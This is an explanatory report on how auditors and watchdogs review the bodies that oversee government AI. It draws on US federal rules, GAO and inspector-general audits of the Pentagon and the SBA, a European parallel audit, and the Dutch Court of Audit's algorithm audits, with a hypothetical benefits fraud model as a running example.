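# External review of the bodies that oversee government AI, and access to the algorithms they oversee

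## Who oversees government AI, and who reviews the overseers

In an external review of government AI, people outside a public organisation examine the AI systems it uses and the officials who oversee them. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact" (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Government in Britain has used at least 55 automated systems, according to *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025). One predicts which social tenants are unlikely to pay their rent, and another determines which prison a person serves a sentence in.

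Agencies that use AI often appoint an internal oversight body, meaning an office, board, committee or officer inside the organisation whose task is to oversee the AI. An external reviewer is outside the organisation's chain of command and examines the AI, the oversight of it, or both. Outsiders tend not to trust an organisation's conclusions about itself. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, attribute this partly to organisations running internal audits in very different ways and rarely sharing the results.

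### A benefits agency that scores claims for fraud

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year and uses a model to look for fraud. The model scores each claim from 0 to 100 using its data (income, household, address, earlier payments). Claims above a set score go to a human reviewer, an official who checks the model's outputs on individual cases and can reject them. Before the system went live, a governance board approved it after reading a test report and an impact assessment. An outside auditor later examines the model, the official's handling of flagged claims and the board's approval.

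How much the official matters depends on how the agency sets up the system. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards describe arrangements ranging from software that lays out options for a person to choose from, to software that decides and acts with nobody involved. Two arrangements in the middle of that range would suit the fraud agency. A flag could be a recommendation that affects the claimant only if the official agrees, or it could stop the payment unless the official steps in. Even with the same model, a busy official would protect claimants far better under the first arrangement.

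### Oversight from inside

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how US federal agencies manage themselves, sets out detailed internal arrangements for overseeing AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum requires every agency head to name a chief AI officer. At least 57 agencies already had one by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The officer must both promote the use of AI in the agency and ensure that the agency follows the rules on it, two duties that can conflict. The officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish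 a summary, which outsiders can follow up.

Large agencies must also have an AI governance board. A deputy secretary or someone of similar rank chairs it, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and the other members come from offices such as legal counsel, privacy, civil rights, budget and cybersecurity. The agency must write an impact assessment for each high-impact system, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The memorandum calls this person an independent reviewer, though the person has to be independent only of the development team.

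The fraud model would very probably come under these rules, because the Office of Management and Budget presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for detecting fraud against government services. A points table that officials wrote by hand would not, because the memorandum excludes systems that run only on rules written by people. A claimant whose payment has stopped could hardly tell which kind of system was used. The memorandum also gives claimants no enforceable rights.

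### The main bodies compared

Arrangements differ between countries, and the entries below simplify them. A supreme audit institution is a country's independent audit office, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Netherlands Court of Audit. A market surveillance authority is a national regulator that enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A fundamental rights authority is an equality body, data protection authority or similar body with access rights under Article 77 of that Act.

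| Body | Who appoints it | To whom it reports | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer (US) | The agency head | The agency head, and the Office of Management and Budget on waivers | Can class a system as high-impact, which brings the safeguards into play |
| AI governance board (US) | The agency | The agency head, through its chair | Has no legal power to demand records; relies on the rank of its chair |
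| Ethics committee | Usually the organisation it advises | The same organisation | Usually nothing |
| Human reviewer | The agency, as employer | A line manager | Can reject the system's output in a single case |
| Supreme audit institution | For the GAO, the president with the Senate's consent | The legislature | Agency records |
| Inspector general (US) | The president with the Senate's consent, or the agency head | The agency head and Congress | Agency records; documents from private firms by subpoena |
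| Market surveillance authority (EU) | The member state | The member state's government or legislature | Documentation, data and, on conditions, source code |
| Fundamental rights authority (EU) | Depends on national law | Often the national parliament | Documentation that the AI Act requires |
| Court | Depends on national law | Nobody, though a higher court can reverse it | Evidence, once someone has brought a case |
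| Researcher or journalist | Nobody | The public | Nothing beyond what freedom-of-information law offers |

The EU also has notified bodies, independent organisations that member states designate to check certain high-risk systems, including some biometric ones, against the AI Act. The last row of the table covers oversight that is weaker in law than in practice. Verma and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica audited it from outside and reported racial bias.

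On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). A federal regulator that examines another agency's AI may now answer to the same person as that agency. The GAO, by contrast, belongs to the legislative branch.

### Inspectors general

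An inspector general is a watchdog within a US agency who is independent of its management by statute. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts 70. Thirty-three serve in the larger "establishments", where the president appoints them with the Senate's consent. Another 30 serve in smaller bodies, where the head of the body usually chooses the inspector general who will audit it.

Under *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, even inspectors general appointed by the president work under the general supervision of the agency head, but the agency head may not stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. There are exceptions for sensitive matters such as intelligence, where the Code lets the Attorney General halt certain audits. Inspectors general hire their own staff and take advice from their own lawyers. The law requires them to have ability in accounting, auditing, financial analysis, law, management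 analysis, public administration or investigations. The list does not include software or statistics, so an inspector general who wants to test the fraud model may well have to recruit or contract people who can.

Inspectors general have broad legal access to agency records. HUD OIG's *The Inspector General Act of 1978*, an older version of the statute on the housing department inspector general's website, covers all records available to the agency that relate to its programmes. An inspector general can subpoena a software supplier but not another federal agency. If agency staff unreasonably refuse a request, the inspector general reports the refusal to the agency head, which is a weak remedy if the head is responsible for the refusal.

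Inspectors general are vulnerable as overseers because the president can remove them, and the law does not appear to limit the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since a 2022 amendment, a detailed, case-specific explanation. The service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) records that in January 2025 President Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general, apparently without the required notice. In 1981, President Reagan dismissed all 15 then in office and later renominated several.

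An inspector general is external to the fraud unit, the chief AI officer and the governance board, but only partly external to the agency head and the president. It seems fair to count inspectors general as external reviewers, though with more reservation when a finding would embarrass someone who can remove them.

### People and procedures, or the system

The auditor in the example could do a governance audit or a system test. A governance audit examines roles, rules, staffing and records, such as who sat on the board, what its members read before approving the model, and whether anyone trained the officials who check flags. A system test measures how often the model is wrong and about whom. Either can find no problems even when claimants are being harmed.

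Suppose that for years the agency's investigators looked mainly at claims from a few poor districts. Most of the fraud they confirmed will come from those districts, and a model trained on their files will give people there higher fraud scores. The model does well when the agency tests it on more files from the same investigations. The board reads the results, asks sensible questions and approves the model. A governance audit would find every document in order even though the model was faulty.

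Suppose the agency fixes the data and the model becomes quite good. Its officials have four minutes to review each flag and confirm nearly all of them, including those caused by a typing error in the claimant's income. A test of the model would not detect this, because the problem is how officials use the score. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems with a decision often start outside the model, in an organisation's purpose for using it or in the assumptions and working habits around it.

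According to Caputo, overseers must be able to understand the reasons and evidence behind a decision and identify the official or institution responsible for it. A system test helps them understand the evidence, and a governance audit can show whose decision it was.

### What "the algorithm" consists of

People who want to inspect a government system often ask for "the algorithm", as if it were one object. In the fraud agency it would be at least seven:

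- Source code, the human-readable program text. For a trained model this covers how to train and run the model, and leaves out what the model learned.
- Model weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which determine its behaviour.
- Thresholds, such as the score above which a claim goes to an official. Together with the rules and weights they make up the decision logic, which turns data about a case into a score or decision.
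- Training data, here the files of past investigations.
- Prompts, the written instructions to a language model, if the agency uses one to summarise each file for the official.
- Logs, which record what happened on each claim: the inputs, the score, the time, the version of the model and what the official did.
- Documentation, including the contract, test reports, impact assessment and board minutes.

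An invented example shows why the threshold should be listed separately. With the threshold at 80, say the system flags 2,000 of the 100,000 claims, and 500 of those are fraudulent. The agency then lowers the threshold to 70 by editing one number in a settings file, leaving the code and the weights unchanged. The system now flags 6,000 claims, of which 700 are fraudulent. The change catches 200 more fraudulent claims and puts 3,800 more honest people under suspicion.

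A request for "the algorithm" leaves the agency to choose what to send. If it sends only the source code, the reviewer cannot reproduce any of the system's scores. A useful request names the parts of the system it covers and their date or version, because the agency may have retrained the model or reworded a prompt since the disputed decision. Sometimes the agency does not have these parts, and its governance board may have approved a system whose inner workings nobody in the agency has seen. The Office of Management and Budget's testing rules require an agency without access to a system's code, models or data to test it some other way, for instance by sending queries and observing the outputs.

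### Reviewability

If all seven parts date from one afternoon, the auditor still can't learn from them how the agency came to want a fraud model or what its officials did last winter. The auditor would need records that the agency kept as it went along. Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process reviewable when the organisation keeps suitable technical and organisational records at every stage, so that someone can later assess a single decision or the whole process.

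The idea comes from English administrative law, the law on how public bodies make decisions. A judge applying it usually examines how the official reached the decision rather than whether it was the right one. The judge asks whether the official took account of everything relevant, ignored what was irrelevant, and made the decision personally instead of handing it to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a court can ask most of these questions about an automated process without understanding how the model works internally. It can look at which factors the designers chose, what data they used to train the model, what information was entered about the claimant, and how far the official relied on the output.

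They divide the process into four stages:

1. Commissioning covers the purpose of the system, the impact assessment and the purchase. For the fraud agency that means the contract and the minutes of the board.
2. Model building covers the collection and cleaning of data, training and testing, including options that the developers tried and dropped.
3. Decision-making covers how the agency deploys the system, how staff use it, and what follows for the claimant.
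4. Investigation covers audits, what they found, and what the agency disclosed to whom.

At the third stage, Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual. For example, logs might record officials closing flags in forty seconds when the manual requires them to read the whole file.

Some of the most important choices are not technical, as the COMPAS dispute shows. Looking only at defendants who stayed out of trouble, ProPublica found that COMPAS had given medium or high risk scores to black people at more than double the rate for white people. The developers replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at broadly the same rate whatever their race. Both statements describe a kind of fairness, and in practice no tool could satisfy both, so somebody has to choose between them. At the fraud agency, a reviewer might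 infer the choice from the model's scores, but would need the paperwork to learn who made it and why.

Agencies sometimes fail to keep such records for bad reasons, and sometimes because nobody thought to write the information down. Cobbe and colleagues call the second case "unwitting opacity". Recording everything would not solve the problem, because too many files can overwhelm a reviewer and detailed logs on benefit claimants are a privacy risk.

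Records can only partly replace tests. A list of inputs will show whether the designers gave the model a claimant's district, but not whether the model inferred it from rent, bus fares and the name of a school. To find that out, the auditor would have to run the model, or at least analyse its scores. Caputo's proposal for American law includes some record-keeping and some testing. Each AI system that an agency uses in an administrative action would have a dossier recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and courts would give more deference to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards.

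## Auditing the offices and boards that oversee AI

The records that Cobbe and colleagues want agencies to keep also show whether the overseers did their jobs. A governance audit based on these records doesn't require reading code, so it suits audit offices whose staff trained in accounting, law or public administration.

### How a governance audit works

Audit offices differ in the details, but the work usually goes roughly in this order:

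1. The auditors choose criteria, meaning the standards they will compare the organisation with. Criteria can come from law, government-wide policy, the organisation's own rules or a published framework.
2. They request documents. At the fraud agency these would include the board's charter, its minutes, the organisation chart and the papers that members received before they approved the model.
3. They interview people at different levels. An auditor might ask the board's chair, the chief AI officer and an official who checks flags who can switch the model off. If they all give different answers, the charter probably has little effect, however clear it looks on paper.
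4. In a large organisation they also survey its units, since they cannot interview everyone.
5. They compare practice with the criteria. Suppose the charter requires a meeting every quarter and the minutes record two in two years. The auditors report the gap, then look for its cause (perhaps nobody replaced the chair) and its effect (perhaps the agency retrained the model twice and the board never heard).
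6. They recommend changes. The organisation replies, and the auditors check later whether it did what it promised.

An audit's criteria determine what can count as a failure. If the fraud agency's charter doesn't mention how often the board must meet, a board that met once in two years has complied with it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a think-tank paper on algorithm audits, uses the term "assessment" for a check against an organisation's own goals, and ranks it below an audit against outside standards.

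### GAO's framework as a source of criteria

US auditors have had a set of outside standards since 2021, in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework*. Its 31 practices fall under four principles, with nine practices on governance, eight on data, nine on performance and five on monitoring, according to *Veterans Affairs*, Harris's (2025) testimony to Congress for GAO. GAO included a practice only if at least two sources had noted its importance, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The framework's audit procedures are based on the types of evidence described in US government auditing standards.

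For each governance practice, the framework gives auditors questions to consider, documents to collect and people to interview. In shortened form:

| Practice | What auditors collect | What they try to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Strategic and implementation plans | Whether the goals are specific and measurable, with a deadline and someone responsible |
| Roles and responsibilities | Organisation charts, board charters, delegations of authority | Whether people at all levels understand their roles, and whether the structure allows timely corrections |
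| Values | Policies, mission statements, design documents | Whether managers have put the stated values into practice |
| Workforce | Job descriptions, training records, performance reviews | Whether staff have the skills and resources for their duties |
| Stakeholder involvement | Outreach documents and correspondence | Whether anyone used the views they gathered |
| Risk management | Risk plans and evaluations | Whether the plan covers civil liberties and bought-in software |
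| Specifications | Architecture diagrams, workflows, test plans | Whether the design fits the programme's goals |
| Compliance | Design and implementation documents | Whether controls exist to keep the system within the law |
| Transparency | Public websites and correspondence | Whether outsiders can learn what the system does and where it fails |

GAO also wants contracts with suppliers to give agencies enough access to data, models and parameters for oversight and auditing. An auditor can easily check this by looking for the clause in the contract. Most of the other questions require more judgment. Many begin "to what extent", so two competent auditors could read the same job descriptions and disagree about whether the staff are good enough. Agencies don't have to follow the framework, but GAO has a legal right to the records it needs to audit them against it.

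### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, applies the method to a very large organisation, the Department of Defense. It examines how the department carries out Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The deputy secretary set out six principles for this approach, known as tenets, in 2021, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort.

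The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) issues the guidance, and the department's components, such as the military services and defence agencies, carry it out. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division, part of the CDAO's office, was meant to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers. The division therefore has to both promote and oversee AI, much like the chief AI officers in civilian agencies.

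Until August 2025 the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The department then placed the office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. A warning about a system now has to go through one more official, whose main job is developing technology, before it reaches the deputy secretary.

The division is also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the full GAO report. By February 2026 the office had filled three. Oliverio (2026) gives the same figure in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete.

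The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to resolve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with. Bot Mutiny mentions the Air Force, which was building its own governance structure and struggled to find out how other components had built theirs. The council resumed meeting in the same month that GAO finished surveying the components. The audit may have prompted this, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. The council has no charter, so nobody has written down how often it must meet or who is responsible for what.

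GAO surveyed ten components between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set one up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
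| Requirements for the system that match the department's tenets | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |

Together, the first two rows imply that at least two components had an oversight body, or the beginnings of one, but had taken no steps towards oversight activities. An auditor who asked only whether a body existed would have given nine of the ten components a good mark.

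GAO warns that ten cases can't show how common these gaps are. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. The components also supplied the answers themselves. A component gains little by inventing a gap, so an admission that no requirement matches the tenets is probably more reliable than a claim that monitoring will happen. Even so, outsiders have few other sources, because OMB exempts the Department of Defense from the annual public inventory of AI uses that civilian agencies must publish, and classified systems are even harder to review.

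Some of the gaps were practical. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force reported that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. A charter for the council would not solve either problem, but it might help the right people meet to discuss them.

GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email but set no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations. One of them asked for a timeline for defining the department's AI workforce. GAO had received no new information on it as of September 2025, and recruitment is hard to plan until that workforce is defined. The office did act on another recommendation, setting up a process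 in 2024 to review each year whether the AI strategy needed updating. GAO accepted this as meeting its request.

The department's own inspector general (DoD OIG) had already examined the same office and found it overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. The delay left others in the department unsure what the office was responsible for and caused confusion with the chief information office. The 2026 GAO report describes a working council with no written responsibilities, so the department was still leaving responsibilities undefined after the inspector general's warning.

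Measuring the department against its own tenets has a weakness, because the department can change them. The secretary's January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" force. It said Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, and it directed the CDAO to bring existing policy into line. If the office rewrites its guidance to match, a later auditor could find full compliance with weaker rules.

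### The federal rule on high-impact AI

Civilian agencies cannot rewrite their criteria so easily, because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets many of them. OMB's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, includes deadlines that auditors can use. Agencies had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, 180 days to publish a compliance plan, and 270 days to write a policy on generative AI. Large agencies also had 90 days to convene a governance board. By April 2026, agencies had to document the required safeguards for every high-impact system and stop using any system that lacked them, apart from permitted exceptions such as waivers.

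These safeguards include testing before use, which the consultancy ML Strategies (2025) lists among the minimum practices. *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, also lists human oversight by trained staff and a remedy or appeal for people affected by an AI-enabled decision. Each agency decides for itself whether a system is high-impact, and it can avoid all of this work by deciding that the system isn't.

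OMB counts a system as high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. A system can meet this definition even with a person in the loop, but use in a sensitive field is not enough, since the output might play only a small part in the decision. For uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as fraud detection, an official who disagrees must put that conclusion in writing and notify the chief AI officer. The chief AI officer can overrule the official and must give the document to OMB if asked. An auditor should therefore ask for the document before arguing about the definition.

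Under a separate exemption, an agency can run a pilot without the safeguards if the pilot is limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer has certified it and keeps a central record of the certification. Where possible, people who may interact with the AI must also be able to opt in and out. This condition suits a chatbot better than a fraud check, since few agencies would let a suspect opt out. A high-impact system is still classed as high-impact while it is exempt.

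### The Small Business Administration

Managers at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, disagreed with their inspector general about this rule. On 28 September 2026, the inspector general published an advisory on the agency's progress with federal AI requirements. According to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026), the agency had not convened its AI governance board, more than a year after the deadline. It also had no finished AI strategy, no generative AI policy and no process for identifying high-impact systems.

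The agency was nevertheless running several AI pilots. One looked for fraud in pandemic assistance loans. Managers said it did not qualify as high-impact, but the inspector general believed it did, because the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory of AI uses.

The inspector general seems to have the stronger argument. The managers might have said that investigators, rather than the model, decide whether a loan is fraudulent. That could be right if investigators treat a flag as one minor clue among many. But OMB presumes the opposite for fraud detection, so the managers would have needed to make their case in writing. The agency was poorly equipped to test that case because it had no process for identifying high-impact systems and no working board. The managers might also have relied on the exemption for pilots, but it would have excused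 them only from the safeguards, and only with the chief AI officer's certification.

The classification matters to borrowers. *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the SBA had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over $10 billion in suspected pandemic fraud. It is unclear how many of the suspensions began with a model's flag, and the number could be small. Bracken describes a $300,000 contract that the agency signed in January with the data company Palantir for a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". In July the agency said it was expanding its work with Palantir, and each expansion makes it harder to describe a project as limited in scale.

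If the inspector general had sampled only from the SBA's published AI inventory, the sample could not have included the fraud pilot, which was missing from that list. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the SBA published no AI inventories from 2021 to 2024 despite a legal duty to do so, and its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. Contracts, budgets and press releases are better places for auditors to look for systems that an agency has left out.

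The inspector general made six recommendations, including that the agency finish the board's charter and convene its members. The agency accepted them all, and the inspector general classed them as resolved. That term is misleading because the work may not have been done. Under the definitions in DoD OIG's evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office, which are typical, a recommendation is resolved when managers agree to act or propose something suitable, and closed only when the inspector general has verified the work. At the SBA, all six recommendations were still open pending evidence.

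### The US tax agency and Virginia

Two more reviews from autumn 2026 found problems with risk assessment. The Internal Revenue Service has hundreds of uses for AI and in some cases had not yet assessed the risks, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*. Assessing a tool that sorts internal emails can probably wait. But a system that helps choose which taxpayers to investigate may well be high-impact, in which case, under M-25-21, the agency should have had safeguards in place by April or stopped using it. Without the assessments, the agency may not know which of these systems are high-impact.

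A Virginia state watchdog examined the state IT agency's oversight of AI and found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). Without guidance, one department might assess risk carefully and another not at all, without either breaking a rule. M-25-21 covers only federal agencies, so an auditor of a state government has to find criteria elsewhere, such as in GAO's framework.

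### Twelve European countries

Supreme audit institutions in twelve countries tried to compare whole governments in the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), which Israel's audit office coordinated for EUROSAI, the European association of such institutions. The audit covers twelve countries: Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. In a parallel audit, each office examines its own government using shared questions, and the offices then combine their answers. These offices voted on nine topics and turned them into more than 92 questions, some requiring a yes or no, others a number or a written answer. The work ran from May 2024 to December 2025.

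All twelve countries reported a dedicated body to oversee AI, but only about half reported published guidelines on it. EUROSAI concludes that ethics often remains a matter of principle, with no consistent way to test whether anyone follows it. Other findings suggest why these bodies might struggle to do more. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts, fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget, and government projects tended to measure efficiency more than risk or model quality.

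Although the answer about oversight bodies was unanimous, the audit doesn't establish that each body meets, has staff or has ever stopped anything. A national regulator in one country may also have little in common with a ministry committee in another. Participants had different mandates, and not all of them could get an answer to every question. Switzerland, for instance, has a strategy for its federal administration rather than for the whole country. The audit is probably best read as a rough survey of how prepared governments are. Still, the gap it found between having a body and telling officials what to do matches the Pentagon survey, where more components had set up a body than had given it activities.

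### Do these audits reward paperwork?

Critics of AI auditing worry about "audit-washing", in which an organisation uses a weak audit to look accountable. The German Marshall Fund warns of false assurance, where people believe that someone has checked a system and stop asking about it. It recommends settling who is auditing, what they examine, why, and by what standards. Its examples come mostly from companies. Google once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against some of its services during the period covered. Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit was independent and severe, but the company promised to carry out only some of the auditors' proposals.

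Governance audits of public bodies look especially open to this criticism because so much of their evidence consists of documents. Most of the SBA inspector general's recommendations ask for a document or a process. An agency could write a charter, a strategy and a generative AI policy in a few weeks without changing how it treats borrowers. The Department of Veterans Affairs is a milder example. GAO found in 2023 that the department had met each of four formal requirements, including publishing an inventory of its AI uses and naming a responsible official, but the inventory left out required information or got it wrong. Harris told Congress that the department had still not fixed this by September 2025, although its listed uses had grown from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024.

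But the main findings at the Pentagon and the SBA were about things that did not happen. A board that has never met cannot have questioned a supplier or turned down a system. With seven of ten posts empty, fewer people are available to write guidance and answer components' questions, and four components described problems that they had to face without the council's help. These failures are substantive and hard to hide with paperwork, since hiring an AI ethicist takes money and a willing candidate. The dispute over the fraud pilot was also substantive, because the managers' answer determined whether borrowers would get safeguards such as an appeal. GAO caught the faults at Veterans Affairs because its auditors read the inventory instead of just confirming that it existed.

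This reply works much better for bad results than for good ones. A board that didn't meet in a given month did not oversee anything that month, but a meeting with a full agenda doesn't prove that it did. A clean governance audit should therefore reassure people only a little, and less if the auditors counted documents without asking what the board had changed. If a board has approved forty systems without altering any of them, the systems may all have been excellent, or the board may have stopped reading the papers.

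For signs of a board's influence, auditors can count the systems it rejected, delayed or approved with conditions, then check whether the conditions were met. They can also work back from the system to the board. At the fraud agency, an auditor could look in the settings file for the date when someone lowered the threshold, then search the board's minutes for any mention of it. If the board never discussed the change, it oversaw the model's purchase but lost track of its use. To find such a change, auditors have to examine the system as well as the board, as the Dutch national audit office has done.

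## Auditing an algorithm together with the controls around it

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examines one algorithm at a time, along with the people, contracts and computer systems around it. At the fraud agency, its auditors would ask who could lower the threshold, whether a log recorded the change and whether anyone tested the new setting first. They would also ask who should have noticed that the number of flags had tripled.

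### What the auditors ask

The Netherlands Court of Audit presented its audit framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The Dutch government had no comparable set of basic requirements at the time. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* (Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues) describes how the Court's staff drew on existing standards and on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Lawyers, data scientists and IT specialists used words such as "bias" and even "algorithm" differently, so the Court held sessions to agree on definitions. It then tried the framework on three algorithms in daily use, ranging from decision trees to a neural network for facial recognition.

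The framework covers simple systems as well as machine learning, so it would apply to a points table that officials wrote by hand. The US rules on high-impact AI leave out such tables.

Auditors begin with general questions, such as whether the algorithm uses personal data and whether it advises an official or decides alone. The answers determine which norms apply. Each norm pairs a risk with a question, as in these examples from the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022):

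| Area | A risk | What auditors ask |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Outside experts build the algorithm, then leave with the knowledge | Did the organisation make and record agreements with them? |
| Model and data | Developers built the model on last year's rules, and the amounts have changed | Does someone regularly update the model to match current law? |
| Privacy | The organisation collects more personal data than it needs | Does it keep the data to a minimum? |
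| IT controls | A former employee can still get into the algorithm | Does the organisation change access rights when staff leave or move jobs? |

Ethics is a fifth perspective, with no norms of its own. The Court uses four ethical principles (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability and transparency) and attaches them to norms in the other perspectives. Whether the data are representative, for example, counts towards three of the four principles. An organisation can't satisfy this part of the audit by publishing a statement of values. But some ethical questions, such as whether the police should forecast crime by neighbourhood at all, don't fit easily under a technical norm.

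### From evidence to a verdict

Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, set out the steps by which the Court reaches a judgment:

1. The auditors rate every control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. A control is any measure that limits a risk, such as a contract clause or a monthly check of access rights.
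2. They classify the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains despite the controls, as low, medium or high. An ineffective control makes it high by default. The auditors can lower it because of the context or because some other measure helps.
3. They decide whether the organisation's use of the algorithm complies with the framework as a whole.
4. If it doesn't, they decide whether to give the responsible minister a "consideration" or record a "shortcoming".

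The evidence for the first step comes mostly from the organisation being audited. In the 2022 audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer asked each organisation to explain how it limited each risk and to provide supporting documents. At least two auditors made the initial assessment, and the whole team then discussed it. The organisation saw the result and could send more documents, after which the auditors rated the controls again.

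The second step leaves the most room for judgment. Suppose the fraud agency has no list of people who can edit the settings file. The control is ineffective, so the residual risk starts at high. If the file sits on a machine that only two people can log in to, the auditors might lower the risk to medium or even low, but the Court has no formula for how far to lower it.

A shortcoming has consequences because it goes into the Court's yearly audit of the ministry. Parliament has this audit when it decides whether to release the minister from responsibility for the year's finances. The Court checks each year whether the minister has fixed the problem, and can upgrade it to a serious shortcoming. The Court did this in 2026 over slow criminal cases, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026).

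### The passport-photo algorithm

One of the nine algorithms in the Algemene Rekenkamer's 2022 audit helps judge whether photos for passports and identity cards are good enough. The National Office for Identity Data uses it, and an outside supplier built and maintains it. The audit findings show how the steps work in practice.

To assess governance, the auditors looked for recorded agreements with the supplier. The contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, so the office could not check whether the software still worked as intended. A missing control counts as ineffective, so the residual risk started at high.

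To check for bias, the auditors asked how the office made sure that choices in the model did not put some groups at a disadvantage. The office didn't know which variables the software used, and the auditors couldn't see them either, though they could in the other eight cases. They found that nobody in the office could tell whether the software discriminated, for instance by rejecting photos of people of a certain nationality more often, but they did not find that it did.

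The auditors looked for a data protection impact assessment, which describes the privacy risks of using personal data and the measures against them, but the office had not written one. The office also could not show that the supplier controlled the IT risks. An official always completed the process and could ignore the software's result. That can lower the residual risk, but it was not enough here, and the algorithm failed on several counts.

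The office accepted most of this in its reply, which appears in the interior ministry's response to the audit, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022). By then the office had written the privacy assessment and set requirements for the supplier, which could no longer change the algorithm without the office's knowledge. The office wanted to keep using the software because people with substandard photos can run into trouble at borders.

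The office also argued that the software checks only how a face is positioned and cropped, and that nobody had complained. Neither argument rules out bias. Software that measures position can still make more mistakes with some faces than with others. Someone whose photo is rejected will usually have another one taken, without learning whether rejection is more common among people who look like them. To test for bias, the office would need to compare rejection rates between groups.

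### The other results from 2022

Three of the nine algorithms, each technically simple, met all the basic requirements. They match traffic fines to addresses, help decide whether people are medically fit to drive, and send municipalities signals for checking welfare payments. The fines agency, for example, had a written agreement on service quality with the vehicle registry and regularly monitored performance and disruptions.

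The other six organisations did not know which members of staff had access to the algorithm and its data, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The replies of five of them are in the Ministerie van BZK letter, alongside that of the identity-data office:

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main problems | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
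| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Sorts businesses' applications for COVID-19 support by risk | IT controls | Stopping would leave struggling businesses without money; staff check high-risk applications |
| Benefits department | Helps assess applications for housing benefit | IT controls | General controls on the wider IT system also cover the algorithm |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | IT controls | The algorithm is simple, and staff review every rejection |
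| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Agreements with the supplier, bias checks, IT controls | Risks are acceptable; without it, more people could end up in the records twice |
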